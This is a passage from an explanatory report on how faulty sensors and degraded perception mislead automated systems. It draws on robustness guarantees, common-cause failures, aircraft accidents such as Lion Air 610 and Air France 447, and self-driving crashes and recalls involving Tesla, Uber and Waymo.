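In one version of the problem, the sensor model is wrong in the same way throughout the task. In the other, the errors can also depend on earlier observations, as they do when a sensor repeats its last reading. The second version is faster to solve and never gives a larger δ than the first. In a simple rover problem with an allowed loss of 10%, δ was 0.108 in the first version and 0.101 in the second.

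The tolerable change varies widely between tasks. In Tiger, where an agent listens at two doors to find out which hides a tiger, a δ of 0.015 can reduce the expected reward by a quarter. In RockSample, where a rover uses a noisy sensor to decide which rocks to collect, the worst possible sensor reduces the expected reward by 35%. A designer who could accept that loss would have a guarantee for every δ up to 1.

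This guarantee limits how often wrong readings occur but not how large their errors are, so it may still not cover a frozen sensor. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.1% to a reading of 80 m when the true distance is 20 m. A sensor stuck at 80 m raises that probability to 100%, so δ would have to be 0.999. If the model assigns that reading a probability of zero, even δ = 1 doesn't cover it, because the method assumes that impossible readings remain impossible. The analysis also requires a model with finitely many states and observations and a policy with finite memory, so it does not apply directly to a network that acts on camera images.

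### When most inputs fail together

All these guarantees except the POMDP analysis require most inputs or votes to be unaffected. Engineers often justify this by assuming that sensors fail independently, but even a small share of common-cause failures can outweigh the independent ones.

Suppose each of three sensors fails on one trip in 1,000. If the failures are independent, two or more sensors fail on about 3 trips in a million. If one in 20 of each sensor's failures has a cause that disables all three, all three fail together on about 50 trips in a million. With five sensors, three fail independently on only about one trip in 100 million, but the common cause still disables all five on 50 trips in a million.

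Sensors can fail together from a shared cause, as when their batteries ran down in the Intel laboratory, but tests often leave out such failures. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026), a benchmark for models that estimate a quantity from other sensors, disturbs one sensor at a time and leaves correlated failures to future versions.

Repeated measurements from one sensor have the same weakness. If an inspection machine wrongly passes a bad part 10% of the time and its errors are independent, it passes the part twice in a row only 1% of the time. If the machine is stuck on "pass", a second measurement doesn't help.

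Jiang proves a general version of this for overlapping predictions. If a fault changes predictions of 10°, 11° and 12° to 15°, 16° and 17°, the median shifts by 5° but the differences between the predictions stay the same, so a monitor that checks only for disagreement detects nothing. An adversarial patch fixed in the scene had nearly this effect, because it appeared in every image. The arm succeeded only 19% of the time, whether it used the mean or the median. When a patch had cut success to 4%, one such monitor never raised an alarm and another raised one in 2% of episodes.

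Comparing each input with its own past behaviour can sometimes reveal a fault that comparisons between inputs miss. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) weights each channel, such as text or sound, partly by a score for how far its data have drifted from the conditions in which it was known to work. The paper calls this score a certificate, but it is not a worst-case proof. In three systems, the score identified the failed channel when the channel's own confidence did not. When the only channel good enough for the task failed, no weighting could fix the problem, and the right response was to give no answer. A moving car can't do that, so it would have to switch to a fallback controller.

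## How have faulty sensors misled automated flight control?

Several airliners have crashed or injured their passengers after automated flight controls acted on false sensor readings. In all but one of the cases below, another sensor on board had the correct value. The cases show how sensors fail in service and how aircraft and crews cope, but not how a learned policy would respond, because engineers wrote the controllers' rules by hand.

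Most of the cases involve the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. A small vane on the side of the nose measures the angle by turning with the airflow. When a stall is near, a device called a stick shaker rattles the pilot's control column.

### Lion Air 610

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Java about 11 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian investigation, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21° higher than the right one from the take-off run until the recording ended. An engineer had installed the left sensor the day before to fix an earlier fault. The sensor was already biased, but the installation test didn't reveal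 this, and the engineer didn't record the test values, although the maintenance rules required it.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at high angles of attack. To compensate, Boeing added a function called MCAS, which pushes the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

1. One of two flight-control computers is in charge, and it receives the angle of attack only from the sensor on its own side. The computers take turns from flight to flight.
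2. If the pilots are flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle exceeds a threshold, MCAS tilts the stabilizer by up to 2.5° at low speed.
3. If a pilot presses the electric trim switch, which moves the stabilizer back, MCAS stops.
4. If the angle is still too high five seconds later, MCAS starts again.

With a healthy sensor, the cycle ends when the nose comes down and the measured angle of attack falls, but a constant bias of 21° kept the reading high whatever the aircraft did, so the cycle continued. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27° per second, while the recorded positions suggest that the pilots' switches moved it by only about 0.2° per second. The pilots therefore needed about four seconds of trim to undo three seconds of MCAS.

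MCAS activated more than 20 times in the last six and a half minutes. The captain countered most activations with several seconds of trim and kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet. He then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed for shorter periods. Before the activations in the table, the stabilizer was at 5.4 on the trim scale, where 0 is fully nose-down.

| Time (UTC) | MCAS active | First officer's trim | Lowest recorded position | Pull on the column |
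|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 s | 1 s | 3.4 | not given |
| 23:31:15 | 3 s | 5 s | 2.9 | 65 lb |
| 23:31:27 | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 23:31:43 | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 | 93 lb |

The pull eventually reached 103 lb (about 47 kg) but still could not hold the aircraft's altitude. US rules limit a short, two-handed pull to 75 lb.

The false angle also distorted the captain's airspeed and altitude readings, because the computers use the angle of attack to correct the air-pressure measurements. The crew therefore had to deal with a stick shaker that rattled for most of the flight, warnings that the speeds and altitudes on the two sides disagreed, and frequent calls from air traffic control. The first officer spent several minutes finding and reading the checklist for unreliable airspeed, but the one for a runaway stabilizer would have helped, because it tells pilots to cut the power to the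 trim motor. Neither the flight manual nor the crew's training mentioned MCAS.

### Why the safeguards missed the bias

The 737 MAX should have displayed a warning when its two angle-of-attack sensors differed by at least 10° for 10 seconds. Because of a software mistake, the warning worked only on aircraft with an optional display. Only about 20% of airlines had chosen that display, and Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in 2020. A working warning would have informed the pilots but would not have stopped MCAS, which did not compare the sensors.

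At one point the left angle-of-attack sensor read 18° and the right one −3°. MCAS should push the nose down at the first angle and do nothing at the second, so no norm-bounded certificate that its action stays unchanged could have covered this error. An automatic check comparing the two sensors could not have identified the faulty one, but it could have switched MCAS off when they disagreed.

Boeing's safety analysis rated an unintended MCAS activation as "major", one level below "hazardous". At that level, the rules did not require a detailed search for single failures that could cause it. In the simulator, Boeing tested a stabilizer movement of 0.6°, the limit at high speed, but did not test the 2.5° allowed at low speed or simulate a false angle of attack. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single activation, because they assumed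 that pilots would fully reverse each movement.

The analysis also assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. On the previous day's flight, the same sensor had the same bias. The crew pulled back on the column within two or three seconds but took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem. They then cut the power to the trim motor and landed safely. Their report didn't mention the stick shaker or the cut-out switches, so the next crew did not learn about either from it.

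### Ethiopian 302 and the redesign of MCAS

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2019), the angle-of-attack reading became erroneous shortly after take-off, and the left stick shaker stayed on until near the end of the flight. The left sensor read about 75° while the right peaked near 15°.

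MCAS again pushed the nose down. This crew did cut the power to the trim motor, as Boeing had advised after the Lion Air crash, but could not move the stabilizer with the manual wheel. They restored the power, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived into the ground.

Investigators agree on the role of MCAS but disagree on other points. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane, and complained that the final Ethiopian report omitted its evidence. The French investigators, BEA (2023), wanted more analysis of the crew's performance, especially before MCAS activated. If the NTSB is right, a badly calibrated part and a bird strike led to the same events, because MCAS responded to any falsely high angle in the same way.

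Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide, and US regulators did not clear it to fly again until November 2020. In its response to the Lion Air report, Boeing described three changes to MCAS. MCAS now activates only if both sensors agree, it activates only once in response to a false angle, and its movement is limited to what pilots can counteract by pulling on the column. The first change would have kept MCAS off on both flights. The other two limit the damage if both sensors are wrong in the same way and so still agree.

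### A height of −8 feet

A decade earlier, another automatic system relied on one sensor although the aircraft carried two. On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed just short of the runway in Amsterdam, killing nine people. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) found that during the approach the left radio altimeter, which measures height with radio waves, read −8 feet. The true height was 1,950 feet, according to AVweb's *Faulty Altimeter Downed Boeing 737, Investigators Say*.

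The autothrottle used the height reading from this altimeter and reduced thrust to idle, as it would just before touchdown. Meanwhile, the autopilot raised the nose to stay on the glide path, the Flight Safety Foundation explains. The aircraft held its path but lost speed and was soon close to a stall.

Air traffic control had brought the aircraft in high and close to the runway. The crew had extra height to lose, so low thrust may have looked normal to them. They added power only when the stick shaker went off, just below 500 feet.

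The radio altimeter on Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 had malfunctioned twice on earlier flights. Albright, a pilot, writes in *Case Study Turkish Airlines 1951* that Boeing knew a faulty altimeter could idle the engines in flight but expected cockpit warnings to alert the crew. After the crash, the Dutch investigators urged Boeing to stress that pilots should not use the autopilot and autothrottle for an approach with a faulty radio altimeter. This advice helps only if the pilots notice the fault. A program could have caught the fault by comparing the two altimeters or by checking how fast the reading changed, since no aircraft descends almost 2,000 feet in an instant.

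### Spikes that passed a filter

The Airbus A330's flight-control computers compare data from three air data units. On 7 October 2008, one of the units on Qantas flight 72 began to send brief false values, or spikes, for every quantity it measured. Two minutes later, according to the official Australian report, ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), spikes in the angle of attack led the computers to pitch the aircraft down at 37,000 feet. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured. The other two units worked normally throughout, as *Qantas Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA flight QF72* notes.

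The computers had a filter for this kind of fault. They normally used the average angle from two of the units. If either value strayed too far from the median of all three, the computers kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds, then returned to current values. A single short spike therefore had no effect. But if a second spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, it entered the average unfiltered.

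If the true angle is 2° and one unit spikes to 50°, the average of the two units is 26°, far above the stall angle, while the median of all three is still 2°. The filter handled short, isolated errors but failed when short errors recurred at a particular interval. The crew regained control and landed safely, and Airbus later redesigned the filter.

### Two frozen sensors against a healthy one

Taking the median of the three angle-of-attack readings would not have helped the XL Airways Germany Airbus A320 that crashed near Perpignan on 27 November 2008, during a check flight before its return to Air New Zealand. FlightGlobal reports that maintenance workers had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier without covering its angle-of-attack sensors. Water entered at least two of the three sensors and froze at cruising altitude. *XL AIRWAYS Germany* (2008) records that the first two sensors were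 stuck from about 32,000 feet until the end of the flight.

The A320's computers normally prevent a stall by limiting the angle of attack. Because the two frozen sensors agreed, the computers rejected the third, the only one working correctly. The crew then deliberately slowed the aircraft at low altitude to demonstrate the stall protection. The frozen readings did not rise with the true angle, so the protection never triggered. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing all seven people on board.

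BEA's *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage* (2010) concludes that the crew didn't know the sensors were blocked. The crew also disregarded the speeds in the test programme, which would have shown them when to stop slowing down.

The two sensors stayed still even while the aircraft descended and slowed down, which a check for movement could have detected without any voting.

### When detection was not enough

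On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, over the Atlantic and disrupted its airspeed measurements. The speed on the captain's display fell from about 275 knots to 60. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the control system detected the problem, rejected the data, disconnected the autopilot and autothrottle, and switched to a mode with fewer protections.

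When the autopilot on Air France Flight 447 disconnected, two copilots had to fly by hand at high altitude without a reliable airspeed. Neither had training for that, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, and neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. The aircraft left its safe range of flight less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, then fell into the ocean, killing all 228 people on board.

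BEA's *Final Report* (2012) calls the disagreement between the measured speeds temporary. The initial fault did not have to last long, because the pilots' control inputs had already destabilised the aircraft. The Simplex design falls back on a verified controller, but here the fallback was a surprised crew with less information and less protection than the autopilot had just had.

European regulators later ordered airlines to replace one model of pitot tube on these aircraft. The replacements are less likely to ice over, but they measure speed in the same way and are exposed to the same icing conditions.

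### The A320 recall of 2025

In a more recent case, the suspected fault was in a flight-control computer rather than a sensor. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet on autopilot when its nose dropped for four or five seconds. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, according to *Single event upset*, from the space-weather centre SIDC. FlightGlobal's *JetBlue A320 lost 100ft altitude in upset that preceded software grounding* reports that US investigators count 22 injured occupants.

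Airbus responded by warning that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight-control data and that a large part of the A320 fleet needed a software fix (Kammel and Philip, 2025, *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*). The notice to airlines in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* identifies software version L104 as the weak point in a computer that controls the elevators and ailerons. Airlines had to replace L104 with version L103+. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft were still grounded.

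The radiation explanation is open to question. Visual Approach's *A320 groundings there was no solar flare* notes that solar radiation was not intense on the day of the incident, and that a strong burst in mid-November caused no known upsets. This is evidence against a solar storm as the cause, but it does not rule out radiation, because a single cosmic ray can change a bit in a computer's memory even when solar activity is low.

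If Airbus is right, the sensors' readings may have been correct, and comparing them would not have revealed the error. A certificate for a neural network would not have covered that error either, because the proof assumes that the computer runs the network correctly.

### Which assumption failed

The table compares the six flights with faulty sensors.

| Flight | Fault | Correct reading available | Assumption that failed |
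|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 610 | bias of 21° in one angle-of-attack sensor | yes | one sensor is enough; the crew will respond in time |
| Ethiopian 302 | falsely high angle from one sensor | yes | one sensor is enough; the crew can take over |
| Turkish 1951 | sudden jump to −8 feet in one altimeter | yes | one sensor is enough; the crew will notice |
| Qantas 72 | repeated spikes from one of three units | yes | errors are short and isolated |
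| XL Airways 888T | two of three angle-of-attack sensors frozen | yes, but outvoted | sensors fail independently |
| Air France 447 | loss of reliable airspeed | no | sensors fail independently; the crew can take over |

The three biases would have been the easiest to detect, because each aircraft had a second sensor of the same kind and the error was large. On these flights, trusting one sensor was far more harmful than losing the function it served would have been. MCAS was meant for unusual manoeuvres near a stall, so switching it off during a normal climb would have done no harm.

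The two cases of icing are harder to prevent because they are common-cause failures. A fourth identical sensor might have frozen with the others. Protecting against this requires a different kind of measurement, or a model that predicts how the reading should change. Such failures also occur in newer aircraft. In July 2024, a Sukhoi Superjet crashed near Moscow on a ferry flight because of faulty angle-of-attack sensors, killing its crew of three.

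A learned policy could make some of these mistakes harder to see. Engineers who read the rules of MCAS could see that it used only one sensor. A neural network that receives both readings may still depend almost entirely on one of them, and its designers might not know until they tested it with a false reading from each sensor in turn.

Accident reports also leave out most of the faults that crews and automation handle safely. KNKT counts 25 cases in 17 years of a Boeing 737's stick shaker going off during or shortly after take-off, and argues that these should have led Boeing to foresee angle-of-attack sensor failures. The flight before Lion Air 610 landed with the same 21° bias, and the Turkish aircraft had twice survived the altimeter fault that later brought it down. Accident reports therefore can't show how often a sensor fault leads to a crash, or how many faults sensor comparisons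 have already stopped.

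## How does self-driving perception fail in glare, weather and unusual scenes?

Glare, fog and dirt can keep a self-driving car's sensors from detecting an obstacle. In several of the best-documented failures, however, visibility was good or the sensors registered the hazard, but the software mishandled it. A better sensor or a check for blocked cameras would not have prevented those failures. Unlike the hand-written flight controllers, modern self-driving systems use neural networks to interpret sensor data, so their failures are closer to those of the learned policies that certificates are meant for.

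### How weather affects each sensor

Cameras record light from the surroundings, while lidar and radar send out their own signal and measure its echo.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | overexposes part of the image | adds background noise | almost no effect |
| Fog | reduces contrast, most of all for distant objects | weakens echoes and adds false ones from droplets | little effect |
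| Heavy rain | drops on the lens distort the image | weaker echoes, false ones from drops and spray | somewhat shorter range |
| Falling snow | hides objects and lane markings | false echoes from flakes | little effect if the snow is dry |
| Dirt or ice on the sensor | blurs or blocks part of the view | blocks part of the view | thick ice or wet snow can block it |

Fog that limits visibility to 100 m leaves an object at that distance with only 5% of its contrast, and an object at 50 m with about 22%. A lidar pulse crosses that 50 m twice, so only about 5% of the usual echo returns. Car radar waves are about 4 mm long, hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet, and pass through almost unaffected. But radar gives only a coarse outline of an object, and software can confuse a stopped car with a bridge or a sign.

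Combining sensors helps if they fail in different conditions, but not if snow covers them all. The benefit also depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose a camera and a radar each detect an obstacle 90% of the time, independently. A car that brakes when either one detects something misses 1% of obstacles, while a car that waits for both misses 19%. If fog cuts the camera's detection rate to 40%, the miss rates rise to 6% and 64%, respectively. Requiring both sensors to agree prevents many false alarms, but one blinded sensor can then keep the car from braking.

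### Williston: a truck crossing the road

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S drove under a semitrailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. He was using Autopilot, which steered the car and held it at 74 mph (119 km/h). The NTSB report describes clear weather, with the sun high and behind the car, and a witness said glare was not a problem.

The car had a camera and a radar, but its records contain no sign that the system detected the truck. Its collision warning and automatic braking were designed to recognise vehicles ahead in the same lane, not vehicles crossing it. The cruise control could brake for an object the camera couldn't classify, but only if the radar also detected it. The images investigators recovered don't show the crash, so we can't tell from them how the truck looked to the camera.

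This limit was common at the time. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry covering 43,781 Teslas. None of the companies it contacted had designed automatic braking for crossing traffic in cars up to the 2016 model year. In NHTSA's track tests, a Tesla avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither the Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to crossing vehicles. NHTSA closed the inquiry without finding a defect.

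The NTSB attributed the crash partly to the truck driver, who failed to give way. It also criticised Tesla for letting drivers use Autopilot on roads the company had not intended it for. In March 2019, another Tesla under partial automation passed beneath a semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020).

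### Tempe: a pedestrian without a history

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* notes that the road was dry and had street lighting. The car carried a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and the system reported no sensor failures during the trip.

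The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 110 m away. She becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about 2 seconds before impact. The other sensors gave the software more than three extra seconds, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. The table summarises the NTSB timeline.

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
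| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left of the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between the two above |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

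Each time the classification changed, the software treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions. If someone is 5.7 m to the left of the car's path and half a second later is 5 m from it, a program can calculate that she is approaching it at 1.4 m/s. From the second position alone, it cannot determine whether she is moving, or how fast and in which direction.

A certificate that small changes in the input cannot alter the classification would not have been enough, because a stable classification can still be wrong. Whenever the software kept the same classification for a moment, it predicted that the pedestrian would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or cyclist normally would. The design did not consider pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

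When the software first classified the woman as a bicycle, the car was almost 50 m away and could have stopped in about 42 m within the software's braking limits. By the time the software predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car needed to brake harder than those limits allowed. The software then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. The human operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking down for most of the last six seconds. The car hit her at about 39 mph (63 km/h).

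Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even if braking can't prevent the collision.

### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

The clearest official evidence about degraded sensors comes from NHTSA's inquiry into Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Tesla system that steers, brakes and accelerates under a driver's supervision. NHTSA opened the inquiry in October 2024 after four reported crashes in reduced visibility.

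Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, and FSD now relies entirely on cameras. Its degradation detection function is supposed to recognise when glare, dust or something similar has spoiled the images and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports nine relevant crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the system failed to recognise the poor visibility or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes of this kind, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

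Tesla started work on an update to degradation detection in June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla said in April 2025 that a new way of processing the camera signal eliminates the effect of glare, but NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed it or in which cars.

Radar could have provided an independent check on the cameras, but a camera-only system has to assess the quality of its images from the images alone.

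In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which could lead it to seek a recall, Transport Topics reports. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and was still under way in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). In July, NHTSA also demanded records connected with an internal Tesla document whose title translates roughly as "radar saves us". That detail is less certain because the source is a Chinese summary of a report by the news site Electrek, 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026).

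### Floods and closed freeways

On 20 April 2026, a Waymo taxi with no one aboard to take over came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed. The flood swept the car away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis*.

The car detected the hazard but responded wrongly. Slowing down is reasonable for a shallow puddle but dangerous for a deep flood. Cameras and lidar mostly register the water's surface, which can look much the same whether the water is 5 cm or a metre deep. As with the range sensor frozen at 80 m, the correct action can differ even when the observation is the same.

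Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim remedy, tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps (NHTSA, 2026). On 18 November 2026, it paused its San Francisco service after several taxis got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand (The Machine Record, 2026, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Reducing the fleet exposed fewer cars to the flooding but did not prevent some of those still running from getting stuck.

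Other incidents involved unusual scenes. In June 2026, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis that might enter closed freeways at speed (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). Some had driven past ramp-closure signs (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The planned remedy was meant to keep cars out of construction zones and help them recognise when they were already in one (NHTSA, 2026, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*). By 29 June, every Waymo car capable of driverless operation had the new software (amended NHTSA report).

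Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles in 2025 after minor crashes with obstacles in the road, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). That December, its taxis stopped in traffic during power cuts in San Francisco and caused gridlock, according to International Business Times UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). Stopping is often the safest fallback for one car, but many stopped cars can block emergency vehicles.

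A Tesla also drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, in October 2026 and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. According to Digital Trends, investigators had not confirmed his account or that poor visibility played a part.

### Simulated weather and detection accuracy

Researchers can isolate the effect of degraded sensors by adding artificial weather to recorded drives. In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) applied 27 corruptions, including weather effects, to camera images and lidar scans from three public datasets. They then tested 24 detectors, which are networks that draw a three-dimensional box around each vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian.

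Camera-only detectors were extremely vulnerable to corrupted images, and detectors that combined cameras with lidar were more robust. Corruptions caused by motion were the most damaging and substantially reduced the accuracy of every detector. Adding lidar helps less against these corruptions, because the car's movement can distort the lidar scan as well as the image.

*RoboBEV* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2023) tests camera-only systems on eight corruptions, including the loss of whole cameras and of single frames. Systems that were more accurate on clean images were generally more accurate on corrupted ones too, but the share of accuracy they lost varied considerably. A developer choosing a detector for a foggy city should therefore compare detectors' accuracy in fog as well as the percentage lost.

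Both benchmarks use recorded drives, so a missed pedestrian lowers the score but never leads to a collision.

### From missed objects to collisions

A drop in detection accuracy doesn't necessarily cause more crashes, partly because most objects don't affect what the car should do. Suppose two detectors each find 95 of the 100 objects around a car. If one misses five parked cars behind a barrier and the other misses four parked cars and a pedestrian in the car's lane, only the second is likely to cause a crash.

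In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) give a route-planning network the true objects, then the detected ones, and measure how much its planned movements change. A detection error that leaves the plan unchanged is not penalized.

The timing of missed detections also matters. Tracking software can bridge scattered misses, but sun glare may make the detector fail in every image until the car changes direction. The detector's average accuracy over a long drive could be the same in both cases. A car can also hit someone its sensors detected in time, as happened to a pedestrian in Tempe.

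Closed-loop tests directly measure whether perception errors make driving unsafe, because the car's actions determine what its sensors record next. In the CARLA simulations in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, most drives became unsafe when learned perception replaced perfect perception. These tests can't show how often such errors cause crashes on real roads, since that depends on how often the test scenarios occur there.

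### Operating limits, self-checks and ISO 21448

A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is built for, which can include road types, speeds, weather and light. Uber limited its Tempe tests to 45 mph and excluded heavy rain and snow, but not darkness. The software enforced the approved routes, but the operator was responsible for following the weather limits. After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that driver-assistance systems enforce their own limits, because drivers can ignore a warning in the manual.

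Visibility can also set a limit on speed. A car that detects obstacles at distance D, takes a time t to react and brakes at a deceleration a can stop in time if

$$vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}\le D.$$

With a detection distance of D = 50 m and braking at a = 6 m/s², a computer that reacts in 0.5 s can drive safely at up to 78 km/h. If a driver has to take over and needs 2 s, the limit falls to 55 km/h. If glare cuts the detection distance to 25 m, the computer's limit falls to 52 km/h. Such a limit works only if the car has an estimate of its current detection distance, which a self-check has to provide.

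A car can check its camera images for overexposed areas, low contrast or a patch that stays the same while the car moves. Dense dust is harder to recognise, because it can hide a vehicle and leave what looks like an empty road. The warning also has to come early enough for someone to act on it, which did not happen in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed.

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as glare that hides a truck or software that has no category for a pedestrian in the middle of a block. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a frozen camera.

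Under ISO 21448, developers identify triggering conditions, such as low sun, and work out which could lead to harm. They then improve the system or restrict its use, and use testing and monitoring on the road to search for hazards they haven't yet thought of. Developers must define and justify how much risk is acceptable, so following the standard does not prove safety in the way that a certificate proves a property of a network.

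### Crashes without a denominator

Crash reports show how a system can fail, but calculating a failure rate also requires the distance driven in the same conditions. Nine crashes would mean one every 110,000 miles if FSD had driven a million miles in glare and dust, but one every 11 million miles if it had driven 100 million. NHTSA gives neither that distance nor a comparable rate for human drivers, who also crash in low sun.

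The count may be too low. NHTSA believes limits in Tesla's internal data and labelling could have led to under-reporting. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified further deaths in federal filings, but redactions limit what the public can learn about them. Recall figures, by contrast, can overstate the number of failures. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars because they all ran the same software, not because each had driven into a flood.

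Waymo calculates from 170 million driverless miles that its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, according to the Los Angeles Times. This is substantial evidence about ordinary driving in the cities it serves. But Waymo collected the data itself, in areas it had mapped, and it can withdraw its cars before a storm while many human drivers stay on the road.

An average over so many miles can also hide a serious weakness in rare conditions. If one mile in 100,000 is flooded, 170 million miles include only 1,700 flooded miles. A car that failed once in every 100 flooded miles would fail 17 times, or once per 10 million miles overall, which would hardly affect its average.
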